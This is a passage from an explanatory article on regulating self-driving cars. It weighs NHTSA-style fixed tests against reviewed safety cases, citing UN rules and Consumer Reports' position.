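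Those figures also show why a maker would find it difficult to offer certainty. The second car could pass its maker's own trial, be certified in good faith, and then fail when NHTSA repeats the test with other cases. Even the same case may give a different result if a cloud changes the light. A maker can gain confidence by testing far more cases than the agency will, but the result is a statistical estimate, which is weaker than the certainty NHTSA has in mind.

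For some behaviour, a fixed test is still the best tool. A regulator can define a cut-in, a stopped school bus or a closed freeway ramp precisely enough to measure how a car responds, and a car that fails should not carry passengers. The test sets a minimum standard for the whole industry, including companies whose safety cases nobody would believe. It would also give outsiders a result to examine, which they don't have for Waymo's criteria or for almost anything about Tesla's.

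The rest of driving needs a safety case like those the UN rules require, reviewed by someone who can reject it. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to use both safety cases and objective tests, and opposes letting a safety case excuse a manufacturer from the standards. The main obstacle is the cost of reviewers who understand neural networks well enough to question the engineers who trained them. Without such reviews, the United States would have to wait for evidence from the road. NHTSA can find a safety defect in a car that meets every federal standard, so it could still recall a system that had passed the new test, but usually only after the system had made the same mistake several times in traffic.
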